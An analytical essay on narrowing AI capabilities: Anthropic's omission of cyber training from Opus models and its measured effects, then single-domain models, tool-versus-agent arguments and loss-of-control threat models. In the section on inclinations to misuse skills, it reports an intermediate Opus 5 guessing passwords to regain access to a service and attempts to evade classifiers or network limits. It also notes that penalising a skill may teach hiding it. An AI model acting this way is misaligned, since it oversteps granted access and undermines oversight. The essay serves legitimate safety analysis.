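Training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose two of 16 attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.125, so each success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has one of −0.125. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This kind of training therefore mainly makes a model reliable at tasks it can already do occasionally.

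Hacking is well suited to reward-based training, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test program worked. A developer who wants to withhold the skill can leave such tasks out, so that training never rewards an attack directly. But training on ordinary debugging still rewards much of what an attacker does, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why a program crashed and trying again after a failure.

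Developers who want to go further and selectively reduce a skill could also drop related tasks, give low scores to attempts that use the skill, or test for it during training and change the mix of tasks whenever the model gets better at it. Giving low scores is the riskiest option because it may teach the model to hide the skill without removing it from the weights, as unlearning often does.

Anthropic's limit on Mythos 5.2's AI-research skills left them at roughly the level of Opus 5.5. An outside tester could check whether a model stays under a ceiling set at the level of one already on sale. A promise to leave out some training tasks is much harder to check and doesn't limit what the model can do.

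### Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would keep Claude Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, in limited release and test new cyber safeguards on weaker models first. Opus 4.7, the first of these weaker models, came out a week later. During its training, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. The announcement didn't describe the method or report any measurement of the effect, so other developers can learn very little from it about whether the experiment worked.

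Anthropic intentionally avoided training the next model, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 was still somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. However, it looked like an excellent substitute for Mythos Preview. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview 158.3 on Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, and that they were within a point of each other on graduate-level science questions. Yet Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit (an attack that takes advantage of a software flaw) in only 8.8% of attempts on the Firefox browser, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. The gap in general capability may be larger than the index suggests, since Anthropic based Opus 4.8's score on only 11 benchmarks and the model was 8.6 points behind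 on a hard software-engineering test.

Mythos 5 followed on 9 June and Opus 5 on 24 July. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company again avoided training the model on cyber tasks, and that the model still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* says that Anthropic left out *offensive* cyber tasks, which is narrower than Anthropic's wording. Anthropic didn't list the tasks it left out, so it is unclear whether they include, for example, finding and fixing a security flaw in a customer's code, which could also count as ordinary programming.

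### Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cyber tests

The Opus 5 system card reports several tests with the safeguards off, some of finding flaws and others of exploiting them:

- OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. The model scores above zero if it finds a flaw that makes the program crash in a particular way, and it gets the top score if it takes control of the program.
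- The Firefox test starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser, which Mozilla has since repaired. The model has to turn one of them into an exploit that copies a secret file. Anthropic ran 250 attempts, with some of the browser's usual defences missing.
- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A complete exploit lets the attacker run any code. The totals below cover 410 attempts per model, and in half of them the testers told the model to keep going if it stopped early.
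- CyScenarioBench, developed by Irregular, tests whole operations in simulated networks with monitoring and simulated employees. The model has to plan many dependent steps and recover from mistakes. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz targets with a flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
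| Full OSS-Fuzz exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 59% |
| Complete ExploitBench exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |

Opus 5 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. On Firefox, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 218 attempts and turned 131 of those (60%) into full exploits. Mythos 5 made at least partial progress in 225 attempts and turned 221 (98%) into full exploits. For Opus 4.8, the share was about 13%.

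These scores can give a rough share of risk removed if Mythos 5 is the frontier model and Opus 4.8 stands for what people could already use. For the Firefox test, the calculation is

(88.4 − 52.4) / (88.4 − 8.8) = 45%

By the same method, Opus 5 removed 1% of the added risk as measured by finding flaws, 69% by full OSS-Fuzz exploits, 25% by ExploitBench and 59% by CyScenarioBench. Test scores don't measure harm, and an attacker who needs only one working exploit may not care much whether the model succeeds in half its attempts or nine-tenths. Because the results vary so widely, a developer who quoted only one test could make Opus 5 look either much safer than Mythos 5 or hardly safer at all.

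### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on single challenges, where they exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text, and on "ranges", which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack. It ran an early version of Opus 5 on three ranges, and Anthropic printed the findings word for word in the system card. The institute concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

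On the "The Last Ones" range, which imitates a company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. On a similar range with basic security added, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. Only Mythos Preview has finished the third range, an industrial control system. Opus 5 completed fewer steps there on average than Mythos Preview but more than Mythos 5.

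According to R&D World, Mythos Preview completed the first range in three of ten attempts in April, and a newer version of the same model completed it in six. By July, a model that Anthropic had deliberately kept from practising cyber tasks was completing it more often than either. With ten attempts per model, the exact order could easily be due to chance.

### Why the tests disagree

The most likely reason is that the ranges and the exploit tests require different skills. The institute builds its ranges around common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker gets through them mostly by exploring patiently and by tracking and combining what it finds, which any good software agent learns to do. The Firefox and ExploitBench tests require the model to build an exploit for a heavily engineered program, which takes more specialised skill. If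 so, leaving out cyber practice would hold a model back more on exploits than on ranges.

CyScenarioBench doesn't fit this explanation well. It also tests long operations in simulated networks, and Opus 5 solved 33.7% of its challenges, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5. One potentially important difference is that its networks respond to intrusions, whereas the institute's ranges recorded detections but nobody acted on them. A less skilled attacker can make easily detected mistakes there and still finish. The institute also allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, which gives a model plenty of room to recover from errors.

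A test can also be too easy to separate two strong models. Epoch AI found that this had obscured an earlier comparison between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because scores on many cyber benchmarks were already close to the maximum. Newer tests such as ExploitBench then showed a large gap in developing exploits. Similarly, Opus 4.8 scored 78.8 on an older benchmark called CyberGym, close to Mythos Preview's 83.1, even though it was far behind on Firefox. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym. "The Last Ones" may also be becoming too easy, since Opus 5 now completes it in eight of ten attempts.

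Which result matters more depends on the hazard. The institute judged that Opus 5, once inside a small company network with weak security, can attack it about as well as Mythos 5 can, so a developer worried about criminals who rob small firms should conclude that the omission removed almost none of the risk. The results are more encouraging for a developer worried about new exploits for a browser with billions of users, because Opus 5 was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at building them.

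### The return of a withheld skill

Three of Anthropic's models from 2026 had no targeted cyber training, and their scores on cyber tests rose with their general ability. Sonnet 5, the weakest, solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges and produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. Opus 4.8 solved 24.4% and produced two, and Opus 5 solved 33.7% and produced 99. Anthropic attributes any cyber skill Sonnet 5 has to its general capabilities. The Decoder reports that the UK institute sees a wider trend of cyber skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

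Gradual improvement can produce a jump as sudden as the one from two exploits to 99. Suppose an attack takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. It then completes the attack with probability p^n.

| Chance of getting each step right | Two-step task | Ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 98% | 96% | 82% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 70% to 90% becomes about 12 times as likely to finish the long task, but less than twice as likely to finish the short one. These numbers are invented, and real models can go back and correct mistakes, but the Firefox results follow a similar pattern. A low score on a long task is weak evidence that a skill will remain absent, because a modest gain in general reliability can restore much of it. Scores on the separate steps, or the rate of partial progress, would give an earlier warning.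 Opus 4.8 finished only 8.8% of its Firefox attempts but already made partial progress in 68.8% of them.

A capable general model is also easier to retrain. When a grader marks attempts as successes or failures, the model learns most from a mixture of the two, and the amount of useful variation is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.08 at Opus 4.8's success rate on Firefox and 0.25, the maximum, at Opus 5's. If all the targets were equally difficult, someone who stole Opus 5 and trained it on similar tasks would start with a training signal about three times as strong as someone who stole Opus 4.8.

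The thief would also find training material more easily than someone trying to restore biology knowledge that had been filtered out, because sets of known software flaws with automatic graders are public. Nobody outside Anthropic can try retraining these models to restore the skill, and the company has not published an experiment of its own. Until it does, withholding a skill should count as protection against people who use the model through a guarded service, but not against anyone who has the weights.

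Leaving a skill out of training doesn't remove a model's inclination to misuse the skills it still has. During internal use, an intermediate version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, which takes no training in hacking. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, a rate comparable to Mythos 5's.

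### Separating the omission from the size of the model

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 comes from the missing practice. A proper test would give two copies of one pretrained model the same post-training, except that only one copy would practise cyber tasks. The difference between their scores would show the effect of leaving out that practice. Anthropic has not published such a comparison, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also differ in other ways.

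Size is the most obvious other difference between the models. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepts that the omission is part of the explanation but suspects that size is also key, because a larger model improves more on the most complex and dangerous tasks than on everyday ones. Anthropic doesn't specify in its account of the cyber tests how much cyber practice Mythos 5 had. If it had little, size and other differences in training would have to explain most of the gap.

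General capability scores support the omission from later training as an explanation for the gap in exploit skill. On Anthropic's capability index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. If the two models are equally capable overall but one is much worse at exploits, the cause is presumably specific to exploits.

The biology results suggest that a general weakness on some long tasks could account for part of the cyber gap. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on most short biology tests but fell behind on long research projects, even though Anthropic reports no comparable effort to withhold biology training. Similarly, in hacking, Opus 5 kept up at finding flaws but fell behind at the longer job of exploiting them. I suspect that both this weakness and the withheld cyber training contributed to the gap, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell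 how much each did.

A matched pair of models would cost much less to train here than with data filtering, because both could start from the same pretrained model. Developers who present an omission as a safety measure could reasonably publish a comparison of the two.

### Other hazards and the remaining safeguards

The omission covered only cyber skills, so it gave no protection against other dangerous skills. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.47 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as able to help people make known biological weapons and gave it the same class of protections as Opus 4.8.

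Anthropic didn't rely on the omission for cybersecurity either. It put safety classifiers on Opus 5 that catch nearly as large a share of harmful cyber requests as Fable 5's do. They block requests to find flaws in compiled programs (the form in which most commercial software is distributed), break into networks, or write exploits. One outside company spent about 100 hours trying to get past them and completed a single test task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely.

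The one large change from Fable was that Opus 5 lets everyone look for flaws in source code. This mostly helps defenders, because developers have the source code of their own programs and attackers often don't. Opus 5's weaker skill at exploiting flaws probably made the change easier to accept, since someone who uses the model to find a flaw gets less help turning it into an attack. Anthropic kept its classifiers but used the omission to relax them.

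### Benefit to ordinary users and to defenders

For most work, Opus 5 was nearly as useful as Fable 5, the version of the frontier model that the public could buy. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% on CursorBench 3.2, a coding test, at $8.23 per task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Anthropic says that Opus 5 also beat Fable 5's best result on a test of operating a computer, at just over a third of the cost. These results show no sign that leaving out cyber practice harmed programming in general, but detecting a small loss would require comparing Opus 5 with a copy that differed only in having had that practice.

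Users also met fewer refusals. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Leaving out the skill doesn't explain the whole drop. Much of it presumably comes from the decision to allow searches of source code, and thezvi suspects that Anthropic had also improved the classifiers. But for a programmer without special access who wanted to check code for security flaws, Opus 5 was more useful than Fable 5, even though Fable's underlying model was stronger.

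Omitting this skill is most likely to hurt vetted defenders, who can use Mythos and sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to repair first. If Anthropic had trained only Opus 5, these defenders would have found flaws almost as well but had more trouble telling which ones were serious.

### Opus 5.5 and the time gained

The gap in Anthropic's own tests closed within months. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in its system card.

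It isn't clear whether Anthropic withheld cyber training from Opus 5.5. The summary of cyber results for Opus 5 begins with a statement that the company hadn't specifically trained the model for cyber tasks, and the summary for Opus 5.5 has no such statement. Anthropic may have stopped leaving out cyber training, or the skill may have come back through general ability. If Mythos 5.1 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, an Opus model reached Mythos 5's level about 15 weeks after Mythos 5 was released. thezvi predicted in July that staying at the size of an Opus and avoiding cyber training "won't work for long" but would buy defenders some time.

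Anthropic responded with tighter safeguards. It temporarily widened Opus 5.5's safety margin against jailbreaks, which causes more false alarms. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), most cybersecurity tasks now go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had left cyber practice out of that older model's training, and it rarely finished an exploit, so it remained useful as a fallback after leaving out the practice was no longer enough to limit its successors' skill.

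A gap opened again in November, this time in finding flaws. Help Net Security reports that on a test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Opus 5.5 missed nearly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.2, a difference of about 150. Some of this is probably ordinary progress over two months, since a Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 achieved in scans of Firefox. Whatever the reason for the gap, defenders who had only Opus 5.5 would have gone without those extra discoveries.

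## Building a model for a single domain

Opus 5 got better at hacking without being trained to hack, because it became more capable in general. A single-domain model never acquires that general ability. For example, a network trained only on protein sequences has no programming skill that could develop into hacking ability. The developer gives up nearly all capabilities outside the domain, and this approach doesn't remove the dangers within it.

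### Three ways to narrow a model

A developer can restrict what a model learns from, what it can output, or whether it can act. People call a model with any of these restrictions "narrow", but each restriction removes different hazards.

Restricting the training data limits what the weights contain. Meta trained ESM-2, a protein language model released in 2022, on protein sequences written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. The model learned to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string. Its training data contained no English sentences, so someone who stole its weights would get only a model of proteins.

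Restricting the output limits what reaches the user. A structure predictor, for instance, takes a sequence and returns the positions of the atoms in the folded protein. The benefit of this restriction depends partly on how much information fits into an answer. If a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of 128,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens can carry up to

1,000 × log₂(128,000) ≈ 17,000 bits

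A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so it cannot contain a laboratory protocol. But a user with a program that proposes candidates can have the model score each one and keep the best, which makes the predictor a crude design tool.

A model that cannot act may give advice, but a person has to carry out each step, such as running commands, spending money or operating laboratory equipment.

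| Restriction | Hazards it removes | Hazards it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from one domain | Misuse outside the domain; most ways of losing control of the model | Misuse inside the domain |
| Limited output | Harmful instructions, malicious code and persuasion | Harmful predictions; searches guided by the model's scores |
| No ability to act | Unauthorised actions by the model itself | Harmful advice; people or programs that act on the advice |

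If someone steals the weights, only the restriction on training data is sure to hold. A developer can restrict outputs by designing a network that produces only coordinates, or by putting a general model behind a program that lets only a number through. A thief can run the general model without that program. A restriction on taking actions is usually as easy to remove, because the same language model can be a chatbot or an agent, depending on the software around it.

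In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use a similar division to explain how people could lose control of an AI system. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness (a lasting preference for some outcomes over others). Removing any one of these should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Single-domain training limits intelligence, and limits on output or action reduce affordances. Neither removes goals, since even a chess program selects moves in order to win, but a chess program has no information about the computer it runs on or the people who could switch it off.

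### Protein-structure prediction

Protein-structure prediction shows how much a narrow model can achieve. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, has about 93 million parameters, far fewer than a typical large language model. It predicts many shapes from the amino-acid sequence in minutes, often almost as accurately as an experiment. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published over 200 million predicted structures, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

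AlphaFold 2 has all three restrictions. It learned from protein sequences and known structures, outputs coordinates with an estimate of their accuracy, and takes no actions. Training it instead of a frontier model avoids essentially all the risk that the frontier model would add from hacking, persuasion and loss of control. Someone working on a harmful protein could still use it, just as a drug developer would.

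Few other problems suit a narrow model so well. Biologists had spent decades depositing measured structures in a public database, so there was plenty of training data. Researchers could check predictions against new measurements, and the question had the same form every time. Drug development as a whole has none of these advantages. It involves reading papers, choosing a disease, planning trials and convincing regulators, and no single dataset covers all of that. A developer should therefore think of this option as a model for one task, or a few closely related tasks, even when the product's name suggests it covers an entire field.

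### The case for tools and services

The best-known arguments for narrower AI are mostly about keeping control of it, and secondarily about misuse. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that wanted to give a superintelligent agent goals friendly to humans. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if the group's best theory had passed every expert check. He thought building a "tool" would be safer.

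His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then displays the result with its reasoning, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution.

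Karnofsky answered several objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it and let a person decide. If it helped improve its own design, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. He did not require the tool to be narrow. His argument covers the tool's ability to act but not the information it can provide, so a general tool of this kind could still give a poisoner instructions.

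In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further and described replacing the single powerful system with "comprehensive AI services". Many systems would each perform a task, and together they would cover everything a general intelligence could do. Some of these services would develop new ones. Agents would be one type of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

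Drexler's services can have narrow tasks without having narrow knowledge. He gives the example of a translator, which can choose better words if it knows more about the world, while still only translating. Restricting only the task should preserve more of the benefit than training on one domain, but it gives up the protection against theft, since the weights of a very knowledgeable translator could contain a lot of hazardous knowledge.

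The AI industry has since developed only partly along these lines. Companies sell separate services for translation, programming and customer support, but many of these services run on the same few general models with different instructions and tools. A product that looks narrow to a customer may therefore run on a frontier model, and the risks of theft and internal use depend on that model rather than on the product.

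In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems with one of these properties, such as AlphaGo, which is highly capable at a single game, and systems with two if they are carefully managed. He would also let developers combine components into a system that is general and capable as a whole, provided that people can monitor how the parts work together.

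Aguirre believes that society would lose little by stopping there. He argues that physics already has physicists, and that medicine has researchers who would make good use of better tools. He accepts that cures would take longer to arrive and considers this a real loss. He also warns that tools aren't inherently safe, comparing a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable agent to a pet tiger. People who have a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards, so he would restrict the public release of powerful tools.

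### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have broad knowledge but no goals. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Training would aim at a single correct probability for every question. If training succeeded completely, the system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Real training only approximates this, and the researchers consider the remaining errors an important problem to solve.

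A Scientist AI would be a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could ask it to help design biological weapons or tailor propaganda. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having another program carry out the answers. They propose having a second copy of the system estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm, and blocking any answer whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

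The researchers also want a Scientist AI to check the actions of other companies' agents, and they say it would need to be at least as capable as those agents. It would then be close to a frontier model in knowledge and reasoning, and worth stealing. Their short-term plan starts by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. If the idea works, it could greatly reduce the risk of losing control, but someone would still have to build and protect a highly capable model.

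### Why users turn tools into agents

In his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued against relying on tool AIs for an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that having a person approve every step slows the system down. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps and the model needs five seconds for each. An agent finishes in about 83 minutes. If a person spends one minute checking each step, the job takes 18 hours, and the company has to pay that person for nearly 17 of them. A company that lets the agent run alone will have lower costs unless the agent makes an expensive mistake.

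Branwen's technical reason is that acting helps a system learn and think. An agent can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem. A tool that passively processes whatever it receives will waste effort on easy cases and lack information about hard ones. If so, taking away a system's ability to act also makes it less intelligent, so developers can't get an equally capable tool just by leaving out the last step, where an agent acts on its decisions.

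Drexler disputes the economic argument. He regards human oversight as a source of value and sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is convincing for rare decisions that a company would want to control anyway, such as which drug to develop, but much less so for the thousands of small decisions involved in writing software, which companies have been most eager to automate. Karnofsky considered the possibility that people would build agents to gain power over rivals, and answered that the solution would then be security measures to stop them. That policy is reasonable, but in proposing it he concedes that people would not choose tools over agents on merit alone.

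Keep The Future Human also relies on rules. Aguirre would permit some autonomy if the developer could guarantee limits on it, by giving the probability of failure and a good reason to believe that figure. He hopes mathematical proofs about programs could eventually provide such guarantees. Today these proofs work only for short programs and simple properties, so they can't yet guarantee limits on a large neural network.

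Branwen's prediction has held up well for general models, as the leading companies now compete to sell agents. A narrow model such as a protein structure predictor has no use for an agent's abilities, such as sending email, but it is much more useful to people when connected to a general agent that can choose which proteins to examine, run the predictor and interpret the results. Anthropic tested a simple version of this arrangement by giving Opus 5 a copy of ESM-2, a powerful chip and up to 24 hours to refine the protein model's predictions.

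A developer therefore can't judge a single-domain model only by what it can do on its own. R_S, the expected harm of the substitute, should include what people could do by combining it with the best agent already on the market. Bengio and colleagues worry that narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, while Drexler thinks that collusion would be fragile and easy to disrupt. The more immediate problem is that an ordinary user can connect the single-domain model to an existing agent, which requires no collusion between them.

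### Hazards inside the domain

If the danger lies in the chosen domain, specialising may increase it. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a developer considers releasing the weights of a protein-design model instead of offering a frontier model through a guarded service:

| Source of added risk | Frontier model | Protein-design model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 40 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 0 |
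| Biological weapons | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 36 |
| Share of risk removed | 0% | 64% |

The specialist removes 64% of the total risk, but it raises the biological weapons risk from 30 to 36, so the share removed there is −20%. The choice looks good to a developer concerned about all three hazards and bad to one concerned mainly about biology.

A small biological model could plausibly be more dangerous than a frontier model in this respect, because it may have learned from far more biological sequences and can propose proteins that don't exist in nature. The company EvolutionaryScale used its protein model ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein only 58% identical to the closest known one. Academic groups also tend to publish such models for anyone to download, without the safety classifiers that frontier companies add to their services.

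The expertise needed to use a single-domain biology model limits who can misuse it. A model that returns a string of amino acids is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask for or how to make and test the result. It is most useful to a trained team, which puts it closer to Anthropic's CB-2 threat model than to CB-1. A general agent could help a less experienced user by choosing the inputs and explaining the outputs, but its advice can't replace the laboratory work.

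### The data that Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Makers of biological models can restrict a domain further by leaving the most hazardous data out of training. Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a research organisation, was trained on the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, but kept those of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria.

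EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with the small version of ESM3, whose weights it published in 2024. It trained this version without viral proteins or proteins from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The company kept the larger versions on its own servers.

The exclusions had roughly the intended effect. Evo 2 predicted the excluded viral genomes poorly, and its estimates of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses were close to useless. ESM3's public version also did worse on viral proteins, but little worse on others. Without data on the most dangerous viruses, the models were still useful for advanced work in related areas of biology. Researchers later used Evo models to design whole bacteriophage genomes, some of which worked in the laboratory and could be a step towards treatments for resistant bacteria.

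However, Evo 2's exclusion also limits its medical uses. It covers the adeno-associated virus used in gene therapy, because that virus infects human cells. Vaccine designers and people who track new variants of a disease also need models that work well on viruses. A developer could exclude only a list of dangerous species, but related viruses share much of their biology, so a model might learn enough from the permitted ones to model the excluded ones.

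Later experiments suggest that the missing ability is not very hard to restore. James Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on viral genomes and found that it improved even on viruses absent from the new training data. Boyi Wei and colleagues (2025) tested several biological models and concluded that current filtering may not work very well. In some cases, further training quickly restored the excluded knowledge. They also found that the filtered models already contained useful signals about viruses, presumably because viral proteins follow the same physical and evolutionary rules as other proteins.

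These recovered abilities were modest. Better predictions on a benchmark are far from a working design, and neither group tried to make anything dangerous. But the data that a biology filter keeps out of a sequence model is easier to obtain than the data a text filter removes. Scientists have put viral genomes in public databases for good reasons, whereas good collections of hazardous papers are hard to assemble. I therefore expect the exclusion to deter casual misuse of published weights but to do little against a competent team.

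### General models on specialists' tasks

People will use a single-domain model only if it beats the general models they already have at something. In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model for finance, using financial text for about half of its data. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, outperformed it on many of the same tasks. Finance tasks involve reading and reasoning about text, which general language models already do well, but biological sequences are harder for them.

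Anthropic gave Opus 5 the virus-shell test on which the Mythos-class models had beaten protein language models, with 1,000 variants to judge. The test is scored by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen working shell as more likely to assemble than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 50%. Opus 5 also beat a simple application of the protein language model ESM-2, using only its own reasoning and no training examples.

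This is impressive for a model trained mostly on other things, but the comparison doesn't include the best specialist models. ESM-2 was four years old, and Anthropic used it without adapting it to the task. A newer protein model, or one trained on measurements from this virus, might have won. In some conditions, Anthropic also let Claude models train their own protein models, and Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 with two of the three datasets. Both identified some of the data as misleading, which a model trained only on protein sequences could not have done, but Opus 5 corrected for it more consistently.

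In another test, the models received RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, then had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Anthropic compared their results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who each had two to three hours. On average, Opus 5 outperformed at least three-quarters of them on both parts. Doing this well requires analysing the data and building a prediction model for it, so Opus 5 was in effect making its own specialised model.

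The system card also reports tests of ordinary life-science work. A few of them are below, with Sonnet 5 as an example of a weaker general model:

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the effects of mutations (ProteinGym Hard) | 36.6% | 45.8% | 47.7% |
| Designing proteins to a specification | 21.2% | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| Organic chemistry | 40.6% | 58.9% | 61.6% |
| Analysing data that human experts could not solve | 34.1% | 46.5% | 49.4% |
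| Analysing gene activity across a tissue slice | 67.8% | 69.2% | 72.5% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 62.3% | 66.7% | 61.1% |

All of these compare one Claude model with another, so they don't show whether any Claude model beats a specialist. ProteinGym Hard comes closest to a specialist's usual work. Its score is a rank correlation with laboratory measurements, where 100% means the model put the mutations in exactly the right order and 0% means its order was no better than random. Makers of protein models often report results on ProteinGym, but Anthropic used its own subset, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these.

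Among the general models, Opus 5 scored twice as high as Sonnet 5 on protein design and 11 points higher on ranking mutations, but only about five points higher on the tissue data. General models are therefore improving quickly at some of the tasks people build specialized models for, so any lead the specialized models have today may not last unless they improve as fast.

General models still depend on specialized models in some cases. The protein-design score includes "folding confidence", a measure from structure-prediction models, so Anthropic used a narrow model to estimate how likely the general model's designs were to fold.

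### Which tasks favour a specialist

Specialized models do best when a task has a fixed form, plenty of non-text data, and an answer that can be checked. Structure prediction is still the clearest case, and none of Anthropic's published life-science tests requires a language model to produce an accurate three-dimensional structure by itself. Bengio and colleagues also mention chess and detecting cancer in medical images as areas where narrow systems can outperform people, and say such systems can be better in their own domains than powerful general ones.

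A specialized model can also need much less computation, which matters when there are many cases. Suppose a laboratory wants to score a million variants of a protein with 700 amino acids. A protein model with 650 million parameters needs about 2 × 650 million × 700 operations per variant, or 9 × 10^11. A general model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about each variant needs about 2 × 10^15, over 2,000 times as many. On one chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the protein model would finish in about 38 minutes and the general model in 58 days. In practice, a good general agent would run or train a specialized model instead of reasoning about every variant, so the laboratory would need both kinds of model.

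A model needs broad knowledge when part of its task is deciding what to do. Finding out why an experiment failed, for instance, may require knowledge of chemistry, equipment and common human mistakes. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives raw biological data and has to answer a question such as which virus infected a sample. It has to choose a method, write the analysis and decide whether the result makes biological sense. A sequence model could help with one of these steps but couldn't organise the rest.

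The difference is clearer on long projects. Anthropic asked models to run a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a budget of $10,000. They had to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, a protein that regulates muscle growth, but not to the near-identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 had two attempts at different effort settings. In one, it stopped trying to distinguish between the two targets and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours.

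Three runs are too few for a firm comparison, and Anthropic did not report making the proteins. But Opus 5 had matched or beaten Mythos 5 on most of the shorter biology tests, so it probably failed at managing the project, since it got stuck repeatedly checking its own work. A specialist model can generate candidate proteins, but it can't decide how to spend the budget or notice that the work has drifted from the project's goal. Human scientists can do both, which supports Aguirre's view that they may need better tools more than they need a replacement.

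How much of a frontier model's benefit is kept therefore depends on the user. A well-staffed laboratory could get much of what it wants from a few good specialist models, especially if it also has access to an existing general model. A small company that wants help with its accounts, contracts and website would get nothing from those specialist models. Even a large collection of specialist models would not be equivalent to a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues point out that learning across many subjects allows a model to reason by analogy, which is one reason frontier models are general.

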